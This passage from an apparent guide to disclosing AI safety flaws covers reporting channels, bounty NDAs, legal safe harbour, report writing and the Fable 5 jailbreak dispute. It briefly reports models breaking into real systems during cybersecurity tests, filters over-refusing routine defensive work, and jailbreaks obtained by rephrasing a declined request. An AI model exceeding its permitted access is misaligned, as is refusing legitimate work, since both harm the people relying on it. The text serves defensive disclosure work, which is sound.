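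A finder also cannot count on the first developer they warn to tell other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its member firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

Companies that receive the same private notice may disclose the problem at different times, as happened in summer 2026, though that case involved incidents during tests and not a misuse finding. In May, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by the firm Irregular. OpenAI said that the test environment had live internet access by mistake, while the models had been told that they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin,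 2026) reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July. The four companies then made separate announcements over seven weeks, with Google last, in September. News outlets reported the breakouts as independent until Irregular confirmed that they were all part of the same issue.

That delay mainly caused confusion, because no outsider could use the announcements to attack anything. With a transferable jailbreak, the harm could be much greater. The first company to announce a fix would tell attackers what to try on the other three. A finder who warns several developers should therefore ask them to agree on a common date for *public* statements too, and say in the notice that other companies have received it. Telling them this also makes it harder for each company to treat the problem as a private matter.

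**Hosting platforms and application makers** are also worth telling, because a fix on the developer's own website may not reach people who use the model elsewhere. The operator of Lychee Generator, for example, could screen uploaded photographs without waiting for VAST to change Tripo. A file-sharing site such as MakerWorld could check posted designs for the finished objects. A list of the kinds of object involved would be enough for either of them, without the full technical report.

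**Open-source maintainers** often take bug reports on a public page, where posting a finding publishes it, so it is better to start with a private message to a named maintainer. Companies already do this for ordinary software bugs. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds in other people's code, including open-source code. A maintainer may be one academic with no security team, so it helps to propose something one person can do, such as adding a filter to the next release or a warning to the documentation.

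**Governments** have powers that companies lack; for example, they can alert police or order a firm to act. They are the right recipients when a finding could contribute to mass casualties, or when the developer ignores a serious warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that NDAs should always leave researchers free to notify governments. Governments can also advise on what to publish. SecureBio, for instance, may consult government, academic and civil-society representatives when it decides whether material is too hazardous to release.

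A government may react more strongly than the finder expects. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only in a narrow area of cybersecurity. So the finder should be especially careful not to overstate the evidence when reporting to a government. An agency may respond very differently to "a printable firearm part" than to "a shape that resembles a firearm part". It may also have its own uses for a flaw that nobody has fixed. Which government to approach may not be obvious, because VAST and Tencent are Chinese companies but the harm from a printed weapon occurs wherever somebody prints it.

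### When the weights are public

Developers will never have a feasible way to fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Waiting therefore does not make publication safer, since a recipe that works on one of those copies today will work just as well in two years. The finder has to decide what to leave out for good. For the same reason, Transluce singles out open-weight models in its exception for dangerous information.

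A private warning is still worth sending, partly because companies that run the current version on their own servers can put a filter in front of it. These filters may protect more people than expected, since many people use open models through a website and never download them. Model hubs, the sites that distribute the weights, could add a warning or restrict further downloads, though anyone who already has a copy can pass it on.

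There was still reason to warn VAST and Tencent, even though the best open model in Liu and colleagues' study roughly matched the best commercial service. A website that accepts a photograph is easier to use than a model that one has to install and run, so a filter on the commercial services would put off some of the less determined people, for whom the uplift is largest.

Findings often apply to both open and closed models. If a jailbreak developed entirely on a downloaded model also works on commercial chatbots, publishing it exposes them too. The researcher should therefore notify the commercial developers, who can still fix their own systems, even though no company's terms applied to the original work.

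The most useful time to find a flaw in an open model is before its release, while the developer can still correct every copy. Evaluators with pre-release access should test the model without its filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters off. SecureBio already asks developers for unfiltered versions in its pre-release assessments, to learn what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. If the unfiltered model is dangerous, the developer can still delay the release or keep the weights private.

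## Finding a channel and the terms attached to it

To warn a developer, a finder needs an address that somebody reads and an understanding of the terms they accept by using it. Some AI companies publish no address, while others publish several, each with its own terms, and a finder who picks the wrong one can lose the right to publish.

### Where to look

Many websites keep a short file called security.txt in a standard place to tell researchers where to send reports. Anthropic's file links to a submission form and the company's disclosure policy, and gives an expiry date of 31 December 2026. If a file's expiry date has passed, perhaps nobody is monitoring the address it lists. A finder can also search bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and then the developer's own security and safety pages.

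Old links may point to a disclosure programme that Anthropic used to run on HackerOne but has since closed. Anthropic now sends reporters to its bug bounty. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also publish policies on the bugs they find in *other* people's software, and an outsider with a flaw to report can easily mistake one of these for the right document.

The next step is to read the policy's scope, which usually lists the systems and the types of problem it covers. For dangerous content, the types matter more. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities such as SQL injection and excludes adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". But in the same policy, Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and gives a separate email address for them. "Out of scope" can therefore mean only that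 the security team won't handle or pay for the report under these rules, but it can also mean that the policy's legal protection doesn't apply.

That address may be out of date too, since Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy gives a different one for jailbreaks. It makes sense to try the newer address first, then the older one if no acknowledgement arrives.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods measured how often a search like this succeeds. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a technology analysis firm, and looked for each company's policy on its own site, in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through web searches. They note that they may have missed a few channels, but that a researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss the same ones.

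No reporting channel was found at 96 of the companies studied, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% ran disclosure programmes that pay nothing, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 8% of companies that make their own models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI problems in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies declared each type of problem in or out of scope:

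| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The percentages are easy to misquote because they are shares of a small number of mentions. The 27% for jailbreaks means that three companies accepted them and eight refused, and those three are about 1% of the whole sample. The paper also gives 42% for harmful output in one place, but 10 out of 22 is 45%.

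The pattern fits Schneier's point about incentives, because model extraction takes something valuable from the company itself. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about content safety. The database probably exaggerates the mismatch because it relies heavily on news coverage, and reporters are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive remark than a quietly repaired leak.

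Writing to a company whose policy doesn't mention AI is worthwhile, because it may still accept the report. Only seven companies explicitly rejected all AI reports, while 115 had a channel but didn't say whether they accepted them. The code editor Cursor was one of the 115, yet it had fixed flaws that involved prompt injection. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their submission forms, which reporters can use even when a company's policy doesn't mention AI.

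### Routes at the large developers

The study's data end in August 2025, and several developers have since changed their programmes. Anthropic has the most routes, and its terms depend on the type of danger:

- Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants apply through HackerOne and sign an NDA. They then receive free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful questions that a jailbreak must get it to answer.
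- Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, as it stood in early 2026, offered a form for the same kind of jailbreak that anyone could use. Anthropic did not say there whether it would reply or when the reporter could publish.
- In summer 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA and publish after agreeing the timing with the company, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.
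- Other jailbreaks and safety problems go to the email address in the bug-bounty policy.

OpenAI's arrangements are similar for biology and narrower elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biological bounty into a permanent private programme, which covers GPT-5.6 and later models and pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The permanent programme fixes a problem with OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications for only two months and covered the model in a single product. Anyone who found a jailbreak outside that period or in another product could not submit it.

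OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for other dangers in March. It mainly covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finder therefore has a better chance of a reward if they can suggest a specific filter as well as show the bad output.

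Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' paid programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies mention only biology on their own pages. Someone with a chemical-weapons jailbreak should ask which route applies before signing anything.

Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported at the time that it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems, which Google encourages people to report by other means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two reporting tools inside Google's products. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produced no acknowledgement. The other was a form for illegal content, and Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither tool lets a reporter describe a method, so they are nearly useless for reporting a universal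 jailbreak. They would be more useful for reporting a single dangerous image, because the reporter only needs to flag the output.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which preceded the AI bounty, also exclude harmful uses that are "already possible with other tools". This uplift test is a reasonable way to decide which reports to pay for, but a poor way to decide which to read, because the finder may not know what other tools can do.

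Like Meta, SpaceXAI excludes jailbreaks and other content problems from its bounty, and it directs reports about them to a safety mailbox. Barton-Cooper sent a report there, as instructed, and received no reply.

VAST and Tencent have no known dedicated channel for reporting dangerous 3D shapes, and the programmes above would be of little use as templates for one because most of them cover text about biology or computer attacks. A finder could write to the company's general security or support contact, without attaching any images or files, and ask who handles misuse of the 3D service. Researchers who published the underlying model may be easier to reach and can often name the right colleague. For a Chinese company, including a short version in Chinese might also help the first reader pass the message on.

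### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly complain that many companies have no official route for reporting jailbreaks, that existing programmes impose overly broad NDAs, and that developers themselves grade the reports by unpublished rules.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write from experience but aren't neutral. Barton-Cooper sent the unanswered report, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. Even FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at these companies, finds that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. The two also say that someone outside a bounty has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. That claim is too strong for biological jailbreaks because Anthropic has a public form for them, though the exception is modest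 because the form doesn't promise an answer.

Google has a serious argument for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. A bounty works best when someone can confirm a bug, fix it and close the case. Piao and colleagues report that Google told researchers a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. If they can't be fully prevented, Google could end up paying indefinitely for variations of one problem. That is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't explain why a person with a working method for extracting weapons instructions can't reach someone who understands it. The point about the user's own session also applies poorly to dangerous content, because the victims are outside the session.

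Companies also have good reasons to want some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty see the test questions and may learn how the filters work, which would help an attacker prepare. Even a jailbreak that no longer works can show someone how to build another.

These reasons justify keeping prompts, outputs and filter details private, possibly for years, but not hiding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak or how many weeks the repair took. The bounty terms restrict both kinds of information. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal only that it exists and that they take part, and they need consent to discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's rule as "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are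 covered by NDA".

Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that the company can manage without such terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic created it after the US government shut down access to Fable 5. This is plausible, but a biological jailbreak might also do more lasting harm than a cyber one, because a pathogen can't be patched like software. That could justify stricter rules on disclosing details without justifying permanent silence.

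The complaint about grading is harder to dismiss, because a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Anthropic, for example, uses an internal rubric and awards its biological bounty at its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that written records of known risks can help people who later sue for negligence, so a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report. They offer no evidence that any particular developer stayed silent for this reason, and outsiders couldn't distinguish such silence from an overloaded inbox.

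### Terms to check before signing

A finder who already has a result should compare what the programme offers with what it would prevent them from doing afterwards. A bounty gives them a likely reader and possibly money, and in return may take away every other option described in the previous section. These are the main points to settle in writing:

- **Duration.** The agreement should say when confidentiality ends. A duty that lasts until the company consents may last forever.
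- **Publication after a fix.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend that an NDA protect full prompts and harmful outputs, but let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a fix or after a set period. The set period matters, because otherwise a company can postpone publication by never declaring the flaw fixed.
- **Other developers.** The finder should have explicit permission to report the same flaw to any other affected company, including its technical details.
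- **Governments.** The finder should be free to tell a relevant authority without first asking the developer. Some laws may protect such reports anyway, but a researcher shouldn't have to rely on a lawyer's interpretation during an emergency.
- **Earlier and rejected findings.** Someone who found the flaw before joining should ask whether submitting it makes it confidential. They should also ask what happens if the company rejects the report. It would be perverse for a company to call a finding unimportant and still forbid its publication.

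If the company refuses to change the terms, the finder can decline the bounty and send the report by email. This may be slower and brings no payment, but it usually doesn't require a contract.

Programmes without an NDA can still impose conditions. In its bug-bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have the company's "written confirmation". A researcher who publishes without it may lose the safe harbour, so a company that never confirms could delay publication indefinitely. However, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, and in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* it encourages researchers to report separately to each affected company.

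### Legal risk and safe harbour

Developers generally forbid customers to seek harmful material, so a researcher who checks whether a service will provide it is probably breaking the terms of use. The company could close the account or sue for breach of contract. Longpre and Appel add that terms often ban "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", and that either ban, read broadly, could cover ordinary research. For instance, a researcher testing a service with a thousand images would almost have to automate the work.

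Breaking a contract is usually not a crime. The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to obtain information from a computer don't break this law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who uploads a photograph through an ordinary account is therefore in a much safer position than someone who breaks into a server. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and "security research" may not include asking a model for instructions to make a weapon.

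HackerOne has tried to close that gap by urging the department to protect good-faith AI research as well, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. It also supported an exemption from the copyright rules against bypassing technical locks, but the Library of Congress did not grant one for AI research in its 2024 review.

New state laws on AI don't help much either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills impose duties on large developers and create no offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour. Disclose.io, which campaigns on behalf of security researchers, worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers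 one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. It presents this as an inference, and notes that developers refused such requests before the bills existed.

Of the ten laws, Connecticut's is the best on this point because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, so an authorised test is not an attack. But the developer may still treat the test as misuse and block the account, and the definition doesn't protect someone who tests whether a model will help make printable weapons.

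In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, and Parliament did not include a defence for good-faith research. The government said in late 2025 that it wanted to add one, so a British researcher should check whether it has. The EU leaves most of the question to its member states. A 2013 directive requires them to criminalise illegal access to information systems, and the later NIS2 directive requires each to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Neither directive gives researchers immunity across the EU, though since 2023 Belgium has protected those who follow its national reporting procedure.

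All these rules concern access to computers. Laws on weapons and other illegal material apply separately, and the researcher's purpose may not matter under them. Sexual images of children carry the most legal risk, because possessing them, or even attaching them to a report, may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn researchers about this. A researcher who comes across such material should not save or forward it, and should ask the authority or hotline that handles it for instructions.

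Company promises fill some of the gaps. In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Anthropic's safe harbour has fairly typical limits. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether the researcher acted in good faith. The promise doesn't mention account closures, and it can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking legal action.

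It is also unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, since the same policy puts them out of scope but invites people to report them by email. A researcher could ask Anthropic before starting, using the address it provides for such questions. Longpre and Appel propose a better test, under which a developer would commit not to sue without evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules.

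Anthropic's safe harbour also requires reports to be "unconditional" and free of threats. A finder who sets a deadline should still be safe if they state the date politely, because the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks reporters to include any plans to publish. Offering to stay silent in return for money would not be safe.

### FLARE-AI and the link to CERT/CC

Someone who finds a flaw that transfers between models may have to repeat this work for a dozen companies. FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system, is meant to let them file one report instead. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

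The 12 reporting systems had little in common. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Nine systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's on HackerOne, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity helps people who fear a lawsuit or a closed account, but it makes it harder to credit them or ask follow-up questions. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that these routes existed.

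FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the system refuses the material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the reporter enters the details and the system produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download this file without sending it to anyone, and the system keeps no copy by default. The reporter can also choose recipients from a list that preselects the developers and coordinators most likely to be affected.

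One of these recipients is CERT/CC, whose coordination platform, VINCE, connects to FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff at CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report that arrives this way. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, and publish a note about it. This is useful for a prompt injection that affects twenty products. It is less clear what they would do about a service that turns a photograph of a knuckleduster into a printable shape, because this misuse doesn't involve breaking into a system.

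Zhu and colleagues launched FLARE-AI as a demonstration with few working connections, so selecting a company's name may not send it the report. It's safer to download the file and also send it to the company directly. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form that regulators require, so using it doesn't fulfil a legal duty to report an incident. Its designers consulted mainly North American and European organisations, which makes it less likely to help finders reach VAST or Tencent. They haven't yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

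### Proposals for a central coordinator

FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it can't make the recipients agree on anything. In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a central Disclosure Coordination Center that would deliver reports, set the publication date for sensitive flaws, and handle developers' requests for more time. A finder would no longer have to negotiate separately with five companies, each of which might want a different date.

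Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that does even more. It would verify reporters' identities, grade jailbreaks against a shared standard, and notify all affected developers and governments at the same time. It would also pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how many jailbreaks were found and how long each developer took to fix them. Those figures would be valuable because nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether private warnings usually lead to fixes.

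The design has some drawbacks. Identity checks would exclude anonymous reporters, who may include the people with most to fear from a developer. An organisation that depends on developers for money might hesitate to publish embarrassing figures about them, so its funding would need to be hard to withdraw. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids the theft risk by not storing reports, so it can't track what happens to them.

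Governments could run such a body, and the United States has started something that sounds similar, a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that uses AI to help coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises for it overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Handling dangerous content is a different job, since there may be no patch for it. Until someone builds a coordinator for that job, CERT/CC is probably the best neutral body to approach when a developer has no channel or doesn't answer, though the finder should first ask whether it will take the case.

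## Writing the report and grading how serious the finding is

A developer that receives a report has to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is, and many reports don't contain enough information to do either. At the DEF CON trial of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure in 2024, 495 participants filed 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers sent most of them back at the first check. The most common problem was that a participant had shown only one bad answer, of a kind the model was already known to be capable of giving.

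### The AI Flaw Report, field by field

A 2025 paper proposed a standard template, the AI Flaw Report, to show finders what to include. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, it covers the system, the timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the developer set priorities. FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system, has a similar but longer form with up to thirty fields, six of them required.

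The entry for the **system** needs to give the model's name and version, how the finder reached it (a website, an API or another company's product) and the finder's location, because local laws differ. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers want all of these details. Most existing forms have a field only for the model. How the finder reached the model mattered in the DEF CON trial, where OLMo ran alongside WildGuard, a second model that screened for harmful requests. The organisers had connected the two more permissively than they realised. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system only told OLMo to refuse, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Many participants therefore thought they were reporting a flaw in the model when the fault was in the connection.

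For **dates**, the finder should give the first and last day of testing and the exact time of a few typical examples. The finder should also include any session or request number the service shows, so the developer can find the exchange in its logs. The developer may keep those logs only briefly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentions that the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. A finder who spends three months polishing a paper before contacting the developer may cite records that no longer exist.

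The **conditions** are whatever somebody else would need to match to reproduce the result: the account type, any settings the finder changed, the language, and whether the request was plain or tried to get past a guardrail. If a plain request produces something dangerous, a guardrail may be missing, and the developer will probably send the report to different people than it would for a jailbreak.

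It helps to separate observation from interpretation when describing **what happened**. The developer can check the observation that "the service accepted a photograph of a knuckleduster and returned a similar shape", but it can dispute the interpretation that "the service arms criminals". The description should also state what the service should have done and cite the rule it broke. If the company has no rule about the object, the finder can say so and cite the law instead. FLARE-AI's sample report, about extracting part of an OpenAI model, relies on an implicit expectation that the company's model weights stay secret.

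The field for **who could be harmed** is easy to fill in badly because software forms mostly cover damage to the system. The finder should name the group of people at risk and the kind of injury. If somebody has already been hurt, the finder should put the evidence at the top of the report, because the problem is then an incident and not only a flaw.

Under **other systems**, a finder can list separately the systems they tested, those they merely suspect, and those whose developers they have told.

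Finally, the report should state the finder's **publication plans**. The organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for setting priorities, but only two of the 12 reporting systems in their survey, CERT/CC's and Google's, collect it. A finder should therefore include a planned publication date even if the form has no space for one.

Longpre and colleagues compared the 12 systems on nearly thirty kinds of information. None of them covers what the same person could do *without* the AI system, so a finder should add a few sentences about it. The dispute over Fable 5, described below, was largely about that question.

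### What to leave out of the first message

A first message may pass through a shared inbox, an outside contractor and a ticketing system before it reaches anyone who can act on it. It should contain enough to get a specialist's attention but nothing that would help a stranger who reads it. It can include the summary, the system, the dates, the rate, the type of danger and the publication plans. Working prompts, test images, full outputs and step-by-step instructions to reproduce the flaw should wait until the developer has named a person and a secure channel, such as an encrypted mailbox or a restricted ticket.

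Often the report doesn't need to include the hazardous material. With a request number, the developer can retrieve the output from its own servers. If the logs are gone, it can usually produce an equivalent using its own pictures, as VAST or Tencent could. Sending a printable weapon file might also be an offence in some countries, even to the company whose model made it. Sexual images of children should not go to the developer at any stage.

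The opposite mistake is to be so discreet that the message looks like spam. A company can't do much with "your model has a serious safety issue, please contact us". Including one redacted example, such as a few harmless lines from the start of a dangerous answer, usually solves this. Any honest description of the image-to-3D finding gives away the method, so checking the address before sending is especially important.

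### Stating how often it happens

The reviewers at DEF CON wanted evidence of a pattern and at first refused to accept single prompts. To keep participants interested, they began paying $50 for a single striking failure and $500 for a systematic one. People could produce individual jailbreaks in bulk, so at the end of the first day the reviewers stopped paying the $50 prize for them. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who disliked both the early refusal and the later rule against jailbreaks. But the $50 prizes in between kept him participating, and he learned to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350.

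The software at the DEF CON event recorded every prompt and response, so nobody could show only the failures. When reviewers spot-checked the data, they found that several reports made claims it did not support. A finder working alone has no such check and should report every attempt, including the number of attempts and bad results, how they chose the requests, and who decided what counted as bad.

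The precision of a reported rate depends on the number of attempts. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three requests to the commercial services, or 0.28%, triggered a moderation flag. Three is a small count, so the figure needs an interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. A standard exact method gives a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.83%.

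But 0.28% is 3 divided by 1,057, and 1,057 is the number of *images*. The researchers tested two commercial services, so there may have been twice as many requests. The paper's appendix is more specific: all three flags came from VAST's API, in a set of 405 images whose quality the researchers had deliberately reduced. The result therefore depends on which count one uses:

| What is counted | Rate | 95% interval |
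|---|---|---|
| 3 flags in 1,057 images | 0.28% | 0.06% to 0.83% |
| 3 flags in 2,114 requests, if both services received every image | 0.14% | 0.03% to 0.41% |
| 3 flags in 405 lower-quality images sent to VAST | 0.74% | 0.15% to 2.15% |
| No flags in 114 original images, if VAST received them all | 0% | 0% to 3.2% |

The last two rows are the useful ones for a report to VAST, because they describe VAST's own service and separate clear pictures from poor ones. All four rows support the conclusion that the filters caught almost nothing.

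Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the 1,057 images as independent when they are versions of only 114 originals. A filter that misses one picture of a knuckleduster will probably miss the next picture of it. The three flagged images showed a knuckleduster and blurred keys, so they may represent only two objects. The collection also includes toy and science-fiction guns, which a good filter should accept. When Liu and colleagues tested their own filters, they left the toys out and had 759 harmful images, which suggests that nearly 300 of the 1,057 were harmless. Three flags in 759 would be a rate of 0.40%.

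The bigger risk is that a busy reader who sees "0.28% flagged" in a subject line will think 0.28% of outputs were harmful, which is almost the reverse of the finding. It is safer to write that the service *accepted* nearly every picture. The figure also doesn't measure what the service produced. A service that accepts a photograph of a key and returns a useless lump has a poor filter but has done little harm, so the report should also give the rate of dangerous outputs and state what counts as dangerous.

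A success rate per attempt can also understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A request that works one time in five has about a 67% chance of working at least once in five attempts. One that works one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts, which an automated script can make within an hour. The finder should repeat some requests word for word to learn whether the variation in results comes from the requests or from the system.

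### A model summary

This is how a first message to VAST about the image-to-3D finding might read, with words in parentheses for the team to fill in:

> The VAST-3D-3.0 API accepts ordinary uploads of photographs of objects that many countries restrict, and returns 3D shapes that resemble them. The objects include knuckledusters, restricted keys, a regulated firearm component and realistic replica handguns. A research team at (institution) ran the tests from (country) between (first date) and (last date). The API accepted all the clear photographs and 402 of 405 lower-quality ones, and rejected the other three under its content policy (0.74%, 95% interval 0.15% to 2.15%). The shapes vary in quality. Some hand-held weapons could injure someone when printed in ordinary plastic. The team measured the firearm component but did not test whether it works. Designs for many common objects like these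 are already online, so the main concern is unusual objects and users with no design skills. One other commercial service and four downloadable models behave similarly, and the team is notifying their developers today. It plans to publish a paper on (date) and will not release printable files. Does the service have a filter for restricted objects? The team would like a named contact and a secure way to send request numbers and further evidence, and can help to test a filter.

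The summary leaves out the study's harmful-cue scores because readers who haven't seen the scoring instructions can't interpret an average of 3.36 out of 5, and including it could lead to an argument about the scale. The summary also identifies the weak evidence, so that a sceptical engineer who tries the firearm component first will not conclude that the whole report is exaggerated.

### The Fable 5 episode

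The summary states what the team found but not how alarmed VAST should be. In June 2026, developers, finders and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a finding was, and one of the most capable AI models in the world went offline for more than two weeks over that question.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against this use, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past Fable's safeguards, and the report reached the US government. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply,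 according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It could not check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its statement that evening, it said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that the demonstration it had seen involved a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. But every other model Anthropic tried, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the technique unlocked only routine defensive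 work, which Fable's filters had been blocking out of caution.

The administration described something far more serious. In its account, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, so the public accounts don't agree on which model was at fault. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the government had tested Fable before its release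 and approved it.

The best-informed outsider was Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic showed her the research paper privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes how the researchers gave Fable code with known or deliberately planted faults. The model declined one request about the code, then did ordinary repair work on it when they asked differently. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. She did not consider this a bypass. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, though she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her.

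More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. They argued that Fable was not uniquely good at this work. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is better evidence about what rival models can do than about what Amazon found. Schneier (2026) was less relaxed, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that somebody had bypassed the restriction within days. That is accurate, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would have gained.

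The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and that prediction seems to have been partly correct. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress in July that no interagency review had preceded the controls and that the law did not require one.

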